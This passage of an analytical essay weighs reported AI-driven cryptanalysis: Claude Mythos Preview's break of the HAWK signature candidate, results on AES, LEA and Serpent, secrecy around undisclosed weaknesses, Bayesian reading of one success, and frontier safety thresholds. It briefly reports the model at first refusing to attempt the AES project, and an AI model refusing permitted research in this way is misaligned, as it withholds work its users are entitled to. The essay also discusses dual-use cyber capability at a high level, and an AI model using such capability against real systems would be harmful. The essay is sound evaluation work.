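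These accounts rest on unnamed sources and do not make clear whether the companies agreed to a request or received an order. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing models' code-breaking abilities and did not mention a pause.

On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). That statement could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in code-breaking research, because such a pause need not slow AI in general.

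### Goldwasser's case against slowing down

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond. But she opposes slowing down discovery itself.

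She argues that trust in a scheme comes from failed attempts to break it, so slowing those attempts would leave less reason to trust it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If American companies stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries can continue, and defenders will learn of a weakness later than they might have.

Goldwasser discloses in her essay that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the public's trust in cryptography. But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security.

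A supporter of a pause could reply that it only needs to give organisations time to migrate. If the companies' unreleased models are a year ahead of anyone else's, a pause would mean a year with no new attacks to steal. The disagreement is largely about how long that lead is, which outsiders can't measure while the companies keep the discovery dates secret.

The lattice papers support Goldwasser's argument. Organisations are moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so this is a bad time to stop looking for flaws in them. A pause on all AI cryptography would have stopped that work too. A narrower pause, covering only attacks on schemes that organisations are about to abandon, would hinder defenders much less.

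### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Withholding a method protects users only until somebody else finds it. Suppose five other groups each have an independent 20% chance per year of discovering a weakness. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 67% within one year (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% within two. On these invented figures, secrecy would protect users fairly well during a migration that finishes in mid-2027, but hardly at all during one that finishes in 2035.

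Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. The evidence would be stronger if both had found the same weaknesses, but they have not said that they did.

Keeping a weakness secret also delays adversaries from reading old messages. The NSA warns that they are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and switching to a new scheme does not protect data they have already copied. The longer they lack a way to decrypt it, the more of those secrets will have lost their value.

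Even naming an affected scheme could help an attacker. After an announcement that a certain scheme has a mathematical weakness, every capable group would know where to aim its models. As Ducas observed of HAWK, knowing the direction makes the rest easier. This is a good reason for the companies to have said so little.

The harm falls mostly on people who have to act without knowing why. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade on the scale of the Y2K repairs, which prepared computers for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes can take important systems offline. With few facts available, people have also tried to use the NSA's technical guidance to work out which schemes are affected, although Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe any of the listed methods as broken.

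Secrecy also keeps the people best able to correct a mistake out of the discussion. Soghoian writes that academic cryptographers have largely been silent about the undisclosed findings, and that those who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and he asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which suggests that it did not, but he was relying on a partner agency that would have had reason to keep such knowledge to itself.

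Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards will hinder criminals but may also hinder outside reviewers. Saarinen used two commercial models to find the flaw in the June attack on HAWK, and safeguards had already kept Fluri and colleagues from testing two other models.

Withholding the methods seems justified while so many systems remain exposed. The case for withholding any indication of severity is weaker. Without naming a scheme, the companies could say whether the best attack is practical, nearly practical or far out of reach, which would greatly help an organisation decide between a six-month migration and a three-year one. They could also publish a hash of their written findings now, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would let anyone check, once the papers came out,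 that the companies had not changed them. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when, or under what conditions, they will publish.

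## What one break shows about a model's ability

Outsiders can examine the HAWK attack in detail, so it is the best public case for judging how well a model breaks codes. To get from "Claude Mythos Preview broke HAWK" to "Claude Mythos Preview is a capable cryptanalyst", a reader has to accept four premises:

- The attack is valid.
- The model supplied the key idea, and the people running it did not.
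- The problem was hard, and cryptographers had not merely neglected it.
- The model would succeed again on other targets.

The evidence is very good for the first premise and gets thinner down the list.

### Whether the attack works

There was reason to be wary at first because two earlier papers from 2026 had described attacks on HAWK that turned out not to work. The May paper also claimed to break ML-KEM and two other schemes. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reports that two experts confirmed fatal flaws in it. Its attack on ML-KEM targeted a quantity that did not depend on the secret key. The June paper relied on a false assumption that had not yet been tested by experiment.

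Anthropic, by contrast, released a program that can generate fresh HAWK-256 keys and attack them, as The Hacker News noted, so the result does not depend on Anthropic having picked two unusually weak keys for its demonstration. Straznickas and Weis ran the attack twice independently on one of those two keys. The runs produced different signing keys, and both worked. HAWK's designers, who had the most to lose, then confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

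More seriously, nobody has run the attack on the sizes meant for real use, so the claim about HAWK-512 is a calculation. Such calculations are often somewhat wrong. In *Cryptanalysis* (2025), Leander, Hadipour and a co-author used graphics processors to test parts of published attacks on three ciphers. The estimates did not fully match the measurements in any of the attacks they considered.

The result against HAWK would hold even if the calculation contained a large error. The cautious, proven figure of 2^108 operations for HAWK-512 is 35 bits below the benchmark of 2^143, so the calculation would have to be wrong by a factor of about 34 billion for the scheme to meet the benchmark. Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES has a much smaller margin, because it gains only 8 to 10 bits. The code recovers a complete key only from a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For the real seven-round cipher,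 Anthropic measured separate components and projected the total from them. A modest error in that estimate could remove much of the improvement.

### Who had the idea

Anthropic has described the human role in the HAWK project in two slightly different ways. In its announcement, it describes "nontechnical direction". In its post on NIST's forum, as quoted by the Qtonic Quantum Research Team, it says the model worked "with minimal technical guidance from people". Minimal guidance could still include a hint, and one good hint can save weeks of work on a problem like this. Anthropic also sells the model, and it has not published a transcript that would show how much technical help people gave.

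The best reply comes from CryptanalysisBench, where nobody helps the model during a run. Mythos 5, an updated version of Mythos Preview, found the new flaws in SpoC and KINDI under those conditions. Anthropic staff helped write the benchmark, so the evidence is not fully independent, and both problems were probably easier than HAWK. But the results make it much more believable that a Claude model could have an original idea without a specialist supplying it.

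Saarinen warns that, in his experience, nobody can reliably get a very advanced result from a single prompt, and a person has to drive the work by asking for code, tests and corrections. He was using models weaker than Mythos Preview. His account still partly fits the HAWK project, because Anthropic's operator also intervened, though apparently to keep the work organised.

Van Gent and Pulles had already shown what an attacker could do with an extra symmetry. There is good evidence that Mythos Preview found the symmetry, which was the missing piece that made their plan work. Saying that it invented the attack would give it credit for their work.

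### Hard or neglected

A problem can stay unsolved for years because it is hard or because few people have tried to solve it. Nobody keeps a record of how many hours experts spent attacking HAWK, so the evidence of their effort is indirect.

Some of the evidence suggests neglect. The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks that too few people have worked on the problems behind public-key cryptography to be certain that no better attacks exist, even for old systems such as RSA, and HAWK dates only from 2022. In the summer of 2026, three attacks on HAWK appeared within two weeks. Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted theirs two days after Anthropic's announcement, so they had almost certainly started work on it earlier. Since several groups reached similar results at about the same time, the attacks probably did not require a large advance on existing work.

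On the other hand, the people who had tried were well placed to succeed. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers, and he and van Gent had written the plan themselves. Yet in 2025 van Gent and Pulles said that their work did not affect HAWK's security and that the new line of attack "may be theoretically interesting on its own", which suggests they did not expect it to break HAWK within about a year. The attack by Mureau and Pellet-Mary is also much weaker than Anthropic's, so it is poor evidence that people were about to find the stronger one.

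The missing step was probably moderately difficult. It was hard enough for motivated specialists to miss, but easier than finding the direction in the first place. HAWK's designer Léo Ducas also sees it this way.

Even if HAWK had been badly neglected, breaking it would still matter, though it would be weaker evidence that the model is a capable cryptanalyst. Anthropic argues that many ciphers protecting modern systems have also received less scrutiny than they deserve. A model that could break only little-studied schemes would therefore still have many potential targets.

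### The dispute over known tools

Green's main point is that the HAWK attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics. Saarinen's list of its components supports this: two well-known symmetries of HAWK's number system, the method of van Gent and Pulles, and a search technique by Ducas. Pulles and Ducas, who helped design HAWK, had therefore already published techniques that the attack uses.

The result can be seen as modest. If every component was already in the literature, the model assembled more than it invented, and it may not be able to help when the components do not exist. Ducas adds that mathematics also needs people to classify, unify and compare results, and he does not think AI routinely does this carefully yet. For example, two people, Mureau and Pellet-Mary, compared the three HAWK attacks.

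Requiring new components would be a strange standard to apply to people, however.

The attack that broke SIKE also depended on an old result, a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, yet the attack is still considered significant. Much good cryptanalysis consists of noticing that a tool from one field fits a problem in another.

Thoroughness also matters more than it might seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 40 tools. There are 9,880 ways to choose three of them, and a specialist who needed a week to judge each combination would take 190 years. Experts save time by skipping most combinations, which look hopeless to them from experience, but they can miss a good one that way. The idea that worked against HAWK was nearly missed like this, when one of Anthropic's agents dismissed it.

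Green's own view that the lack of new mathematics is a reason for concern therefore seems the better reading. It is fair to say that the model only combined known tools, but that is a poor reason to expect little from it, at least in fields with many tools and few people.

It is harder to tell how far the ability extends. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) calls the HAWK result a meaningful break but is confident that language models won't break any established scheme. Most of his argument concerns symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions and ciphers such as AES. Attackers can reason about the clean mathematical structure of lattice schemes such as HAWK. Designers of symmetric ciphers try to remove any such structure, leaving a long sequence of simple operations with no useful higher-level description. Attacks on these ciphers are mostly variations on changing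 the input slightly and looking for statistical patterns in how the output changes. Researchers have explored that approach for decades, and it often requires experiments whose results nobody can fully explain.

Aumasson thinks the most significant result of the AES project may be that Mythos Preview found nothing stronger than a small improvement on seven rounds. This failure is useful to know about, but it comes from one project that lasted about a week, in which the model at first refused to try. It is much weaker evidence than the decades of failed human attacks that Aumasson also cites.

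### LEA, Serpent and other targets

Anthropic kept looking for attacks after its work on HAWK and AES. Its July announcement describes several further results, including two practical attacks on shortened versions of the symmetric ciphers LEA and Serpent.

LEA is a 24-round cipher for low-power devices and part of an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, which would take ten trillion years to collect at a billion pairs a second. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages, or about one second's worth at the same rate, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic can check the attack by seeing whether it recovers a randomly chosen key. The company was still working out why some keys are harder to recover and how well the attack extends to 14 rounds.

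Serpent, a finalist in the contest that produced AES, has 32 rounds. Mythos Preview found a practical way to recover the key from a six-round version. Anthropic says the best published attack takes 2^90 decryptions, which matches a figure in *Preliminary Cryptanalysis of Reduced-Round Serpent* (Kohno, Kelsey and Schneier, 2000). If Anthropic meant that attack, it had been the best published one for 26 years.

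But cryptanalysts had not spent those 26 years trying to beat it. Kohno and colleagues went on to attack nine rounds in the same paper, and others later reached twelve. Cryptanalysts get more credit for attacking an extra round than for making an old six-round attack practical to run, so few had much reason to go back. The Serpent result may therefore be another case of a model doing well on a problem people had stopped working on.

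These findings count against a strong version of Aumasson's argument. LEA consists of additions, rotations and a simple bitwise operation called XOR, as does the hash function he uses to illustrate a lack of structure. Yet the model improved far more on LEA than on AES. It gained less than a factor of ten on Poseidon, a hash function Aumasson names as an exception because it has mathematical structure. Structure alone evidently does not predict where the model will do well. The findings do not contradict his actual forecast, which concerns full-strength ciphers, because the LEA result covers only 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds.

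The LEA and Serpent results are encouraging but incomplete evidence that the HAWK success would recur. Both attacks run, so they are probably valid. But the targets were shortened ciphers, and Anthropic chose which results to mention and left the full details for later. It also reported gains of less than tenfold on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash function SHA-1. Those gains are closer to the AES result than to the HAWK one. Schneier, who co-wrote the 2000 Serpent paper, called the July findings early results but worth watching.

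Other people have succeeded with other models. McEliece is an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes, a different branch of mathematics from lattices. A research institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes in 2023 and 2024 for recovering secret keys from challenge versions of it. Saarinen's experiments with AI led to an extension of a published attack, which he used to recover five keys that nobody had recovered by the deadline. Three took less than seven minutes each on a laptop. The prizes would have been worth $50,000 if the contest had still been open.

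His attack works only for particular parameters and does not threaten the standard version of McEliece. A specialist also directed the work throughout, so the records show much more about what an expert can do with AI than about what a model can do alone. Aumasson reports something similar for a related skill. He asked language models to look for errors in the security proofs of papers from a leading 2026 cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them, though a flawed proof does not mean the theorem is false.

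### One success and a success rate

A single verified success disproves the claim that AI models can't do something. It was wrong to say in early 2026 that no AI model could find an attack that specialists had missed on a serious signature scheme, and failures on other schemes, however many, don't change that.

The refutation covers only the conditions under which the model succeeded. Mythos Preview had about 60 hours, roughly $100,000 of computing, several cooperating agents, and a library of papers that included the plan by van Gent and Pulles. The HAWK break therefore does not refute the claims that a model needs a published plan or that it could not do the same for $100. The SpoC and KINDI results are better evidence against those claims because the models had two hours and no known route. However, the targets were probably easier.

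One success also does not give a useful success rate. The calculation that put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Zero Energy above 78%, after 12 successes in 12 runs, gives a lower bound of only 5% for one success in one run. That bound applies only to how often Mythos Preview would find the HAWK attack if Anthropic repeated the project. To estimate how often the model would break other schemes, a tester would need to try it on a sample of them.

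### A worked estimate

Bayes' rule determines how much one result should change confidence in a claim. The new odds that the claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

This example uses invented numbers. A model counts as broadly capable if, with a budget like the one for HAWK, it would find an important new attack on 12% of serious schemes. A model without this ability would find one on 2%, perhaps because it is occasionally given a problem that suits it. The broadly capable model is therefore six times as likely to succeed on one scheme.

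Someone who gave Mythos Preview a 20% chance of being broadly capable started with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After the success, the odds are

0.25 × 6 = 1.5,

which is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. One result has taken the claim from unlikely to more likely than not.

This assumes that the testers tried one scheme and would have reported a failure. If they tried many schemes and reported only that at least one attack worked, the success is less surprising, because even a model without broad ability will eventually break one by luck. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one success in n schemes is 1 − 0.88^n for the broadly capable model and 1 − 0.98^n for the other.

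| Schemes tried | At least one success, if broadly capable | At least one success, if not | Ratio | Probability that the model is broadly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% | 6.0 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% | 18% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 34 | 99% | 50% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 1.2 | 22% |

With 34 schemes, the ratio falls to two and the probability to 33%. With 100, the probability is barely different from the starting figure of 20%, even though the attack is equally valid and clever in every row.

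Anthropic has not said how many schemes it tried. It says it broadened its search after seeing the HAWK and AES results, which suggests that it had tried only a few before then. But it also describes those two attacks as the strongest it had found by July, so it selected them from a larger set. The true number is probably in the upper half of the table.

### What would change the estimate

A list of failed targets would help most. With the same invented numbers, each reported failure multiplies the odds by 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.9, while each success multiplies them by six. One success and nine failures would put the probability at 36%, and two successes and eight failures would put it at 79%. Because each failure lowers the odds so little in this calculation, a developer that believes its model is broadly capable has good reason to publish the failures.

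The LEA and Serpent results should raise the estimate, but by less than two more full successes would. Two more full successes would bring the total multiplier on the odds to 216 and the probability to 98%. But the 12% and 2% were rates for attacks on complete schemes, and a model without broad ability might well make progress on shortened ciphers. The size of the increase depends on how many other shortened ciphers Anthropic tried.

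Repeating the HAWK project would show whether the discovery was a fluke. Ten more runs would cost about a million dollars at July's prices. The testers would have to use Mythos Preview or another model trained before the attack became public, since a newer model could remember the answer, and keep the paper out of the model's library.

If several cheap models found the same symmetry from the same papers, AI would look more capable in general, but the problem would look easier and Mythos Preview less exceptional. The attack that Hengyi Luo attributes to GPT-5.6 is a partial example of this. Qtonic treats it as evidence that the ability is spreading beyond one laboratory, which is plausible, although the attack is weaker and Luo is an expert on HAWK.

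The most informative test would use schemes that no model has seen broken. Eight candidates remain in the NIST contest that HAWK left, and cryptographers keep proposing new designs. According to Qtonic, participants in the forum thread about HAWK wanted AI-generated attacks to come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on small versions, and one called for shared rules on how to judge such claims. Those rules would make it easier to check whether an attack works, but readers still couldn't tell how many schemes had withstood the model unless testers also named their targets and budgets in advance and published every outcome.

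## Whether a broken candidate is evidence of danger

Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK harmed nobody, and people who accept the result disagree about how worrying it is. Anthropic called its HAWK and AES attacks "expected results", because the point of a public contest is to find flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the findings as a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

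The entry gives a poor reason for this label. It cites a risk that future quantum computers and AI together could break Bitcoin's cryptography, but Bitcoin does not use HAWK, and the HAWK attack runs on ordinary computers. The entry's text is also AI-generated, and the monitor warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The label may still be right, since "plausibly" is a weak standard to meet.

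According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, some news outlets overstated the findings by announcing that AI had broken post-quantum encryption, and others understated them by dismissing them as mere coding errors.

An ability like this can hurt someone only if people use the flawed scheme and the attack works against it at full strength. A hostile person must also be able to produce the attack and use it against a victim.

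### From a candidate to a scheme in use

Straznickas and Weis write that the HAWK attack does not work even against the related scheme Falcon. The ability that produced the attack might carry over to other schemes, but candidates are a biased sample for judging that, because only the ones that survive become standards. Researchers had broken nearly half of the original post-quantum submissions by late 2023, so breaking a candidate is fairly normal. This supports Anthropic's view that the review process worked.

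The vetting process worked partly because the attack came while HAWK was still a candidate. Matthew Green, on Cryptography Engineering, thought HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard. If the attack had appeared in 2035, with HAWK in passports and smart cards, it would have caused the situation Fluri and colleagues warn about, in which one break affects every system built on a primitive, and replacing the primitive takes years.

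Someone who breaks an encryption scheme can read messages recorded years ago, while someone who breaks a signature scheme can only deceive people from then on. But some signing keys have to last a long time. If a device accepts any update signed with a particular key, and nobody can change that key, it will also accept a forged update ten years later. The commentary *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* calls this problem "trust now, forge later".

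Organisations are already replacing their public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Green therefore thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding flaws in the replacements. His argument is persuasive for schemes still under review, less so for ML-KEM, which most browsers already support, and least so for the older schemes, which will stay in use for years while organisations replace them.

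Green makes an exception for a future in which AI undermines all the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, because there would be nothing to move to. Cong Ling raised a similar worst case in the forum post that Saarinen reproduces, in which AI breaks every cryptosystem people have designed. One broken candidate is very little evidence for that. Saarinen himself is calmer, pointing out that AI can't find flaws that don't exist. He expects it to help prove schemes secure, although some of the proofs may be too complex for people to understand.

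### From a weakened version to full strength

Anthropic's code needs about 3.7 hours on a 96-core server to break HAWK-256, the small challenge version. A rough calculation shows how far that is from HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use. By the rule of thumb for lattice searches, one search takes about 2^75 steps for HAWK-512 and 2^38 for HAWK-256, a ratio of 2^37, or about 137 billion. Scaling up the running time gives

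3.7 hours × 137 billion ≈ 507 billion hours,

or about 58 million years on one server. A million servers would need 58 years and, at an assumed $4 an hour each, would cost about $2 trillion. The real cost would probably be higher, because the calculation ignores the enormous memory that the larger search needs.

Nobody is going to spend $2 trillion to forge a signature. But if better hardware and algorithms made the search a thousand times cheaper, the price would fall to $2 billion, and a government might pay that for the key that signs a major operating system's updates. The designers' original estimate implies a cost 2^57 times higher, which would leave ample room for improvements in attacks. Because the attack removed that margin, nobody should choose the scheme for keys that must last decades.

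PRESENT, a small standardised cipher, is a more extreme example than AES of a cipher with an attack that covers most of its rounds but is useless in practice. Fluri and colleagues list an attack on 29 of its 31 rounds that takes about 2^79 steps and needs the encryptions of nearly all 2^64 possible message blocks.

Cryptographers often rate an attack by the largest of its time, data and memory requirements. Anthropic's gain on seven-round AES is also smaller by that measure. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* notes that a rebalanced version of the attack lowers the figure from 2^99 to 2^96.3, an improvement of only about 6.5 times.

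The attack on 13 rounds of LEA is a better reason for concern because it is practical, though the remaining 11 rounds may still resist attack for decades.

### From Anthropic's budget to an attacker's

The HAWK attack cost roughly $100,000, which any government and many criminal groups could afford. But that was the cost of a project that succeeded. If only one such project in ten succeeded, each successful attack would cost about $1 million on average, and the attacker would have to start paying without knowing whether the target had a flaw.

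Access to the model was a bigger obstacle than money, since Anthropic had restricted it. An attacker would have had to steal the model, get past the vetting or wait for an unrestricted equivalent. That wait may not be long, because GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke most of the schemes in CryptanalysisBench that have known practical attacks. Breaking those schemes is much easier than finding a new attack on HAWK, however.

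The shortage of experts to check results would slow criminals much less than it slows academics, because a criminal has no use for a theoretical attack and can check a practical one by running it.

Attackers can also choose targets that nobody has reviewed. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* argues that the greater exposure is in proprietary ciphers in industrial and defence products, national algorithms and home-made protocols, and that HAWK and AES are the wrong things to worry about. Researchers who publish their findings will usually test new models on famous standards first, so an attacker may be the first to examine an obscure cipher seriously.

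That seems right about where the easiest breaks are likely to be. But an attacker would first need to obtain the design of a secret cipher, and a company that invented its own cipher has probably left other weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

### From a forged signature to a victim

Suppose a home router company signs its software updates with a weak scheme, and a thief recovers the signing key. The thief still has to write a malicious update, get it onto routers that normally fetch updates from the company's server, and make money from the routers before anyone notices. The company can revoke the key if it finds out in time and has built a way to do so.

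These later steps used to require a different kind of expert. A mathematician who could break a signature scheme might not know how to take over a router. But Mythos Preview can also write exploits for browsers and operating systems, and it has taken over a small simulated company network. One model may be able to do work that once required several kinds of expert. Testers measured these abilities separately, so the results don't show how well the model would combine them.

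### What a second model changes

An attacker gains little from a new model if an older model or a competent person can already do the same job. Hengyi Luo's attack on HAWK, which he attributes to GPT-5.6, therefore seems to make Anthropic's attack on the scheme less important.

Mythos Preview greatly improved the best known attack on HAWK but perhaps made little difference to HAWK's candidacy. By the rule of thumb, a search in Anthropic's attack on HAWK-512 takes 37 fewer bits of work than one in Luo's, a factor of more than 100 billion. But Luo's attack alone might have been enough to end the candidacy, because its 20-bit improvement lowers the designers' estimate from 2^150 to about 2^130, well below NIST's benchmark of 2^143.

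A second capable model can also make the overall danger harder to see. Suppose two companies' models would each find a usable flaw in 30% of the ciphers that banks rely on, and always in the same ciphers. Each company could truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, because withdrawing it would still leave 30% of the ciphers exposed to the other. If the models' successes were independent, together they would find flaws in 51% of the ciphers, and each model would add 21 percentage points.

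Anthropic anticipates this problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. When a comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, though, so these rules may never apply to code-breaking.

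*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* counts three efforts within twelve days: Anthropic's, Luo's, and Saarinen's recovery of McEliece challenge keys. It concludes that the ability has spread across the leading models. If that is true, even only for expert users, one company's restrictions will gain defenders less time.

### The danger thresholds applied to HAWK

Applying OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds to the HAWK result shows how well those thresholds fit this kind of ability, although they do not bind Anthropic. The first eight rows below use the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

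| Clause | What happened with HAWK | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | The model attacked nobody's system | No |
| High: automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | The work was mostly automated, but nobody used HAWK | No |
| Critical, first route: working zero-day exploits | The flaw was new, but the attack ran only on the challenge version, and the clause does not mention cryptography | Unclear |
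| Critical, first route: all severity levels | The clause does not explain how to grade a flaw in a scheme without users | Silent |
| Critical, first route: many hardened, real-world critical systems | The model broke one scheme, which was in no real system | No |
| Critical, first route: no human intervention | A person gave occasional guidance | No, read strictly |
| Critical, second route: a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish | The attack was new and produced working keys, but for a published challenge | Partly |
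| Critical, second route: given only a high-level goal | The operator also helped to manage the project | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind: enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Forging HAWK signatures could not hurt anyone | No |
| Anthropic's RSP | It has no cyber threshold | Silent |

The HAWK result does not clearly meet any of these clauses. Mythos Preview might still reach the thresholds overall, since its record of exploiting ordinary software is much more relevant to them.

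Several of the answers depend on HAWK having no users. If millions of smart cards had relied on HAWK-256, the flaw would have mattered in practice and forged signatures could have caused harm, but Mythos Preview would have been no more capable. A threshold for code-breaking would measure ability better if it accounted for how much expert review a scheme had survived and how far the attack reduced its security below the claimed level.

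The RSP's threshold for automated research comes close to covering this ability. It applies to models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, and code-breaking would also fit. But Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research against this threshold, and finding one missing step in 60 hours doesn't show that a model could replace a large team.

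### Trigger evidence and warning evidence

Trigger evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, so the developer must apply the safeguards it promised. Warning evidence is weaker but can still justify more tests and some precautions. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have Critical ability. That announcement relied on warning evidence from a few days of test results and experts' assessments. By September, OpenAI had trigger evidence.

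OpenAI had put many Astra workloads on hold by mid-August rather than waiting for September. Warning signs can therefore justify an expensive precaution if the possible harm is large enough.

The HAWK result was a weaker warning because it was further from any threshold. It was a good reason to test models on schemes in use, and to decide in advance whom to tell if a scheme failed. Ten more projects as expensive as the HAWK one would cost about $1 million. If they had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a $1 billion loss, their expected benefit would roughly equal their cost. Withholding a model that earns billions would require much stronger evidence.

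Anthropic's response largely fits this reasoning. It broadened its search for attacks, consulted the US government, and asked in July how researchers should react if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects. But it did not add a code-breaking threshold, even though the current RSP took effect after Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers.

### Judging the warning in hindsight

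In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. This makes the break of HAWK look like an early warning, and some earlier statements support that reading. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models' mathematical abilities "may soon have more practical consequences" and that nobody should assume they would stop improving. Fluri and colleagues called their results an early and conservative indicator.

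However, Anthropic's warning may not have been a prediction. VandeHei says the companies and the government had been discussing the subject since the summer. If Anthropic already knew or suspected in July that a scheme in use was weak, its warning was based on more than HAWK.

The December findings also do not show how dangerous AI code-breaking ability is, because their severity is still secret. If the attacks turn out to need far too many resources to be practical, people who thought in July that the ability was impressive but not yet dangerous may still have been right.

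Sceptics' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* admitted after the HAWK result that its writer had been wrong to argue in June 2025 that AI would attack implementations and people, "never the math". It then advised companies to leave their plans for standard algorithms alone and worry about obscure ciphers. That was reasonable on the public evidence in July, but by December the two AI companies were bringing forward their own migrations because of weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Aumasson's forecast that language models won't break established symmetric ciphers may still be correct, since nobody has said which schemes are affected.

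On 29 July, outsiders knew that a model had broken one candidate, HAWK, by completing a plan that experts had published. It would have been reasonable to expect a model to find some weakness in deployed cryptography within a few years, but bold to expect one by December. The public warnings gave no date and named no type of scheme. Hardly anyone would have called HAWK a false alarm if nothing had happened by December, so what did happen only modestly supports the people who gave the warnings.
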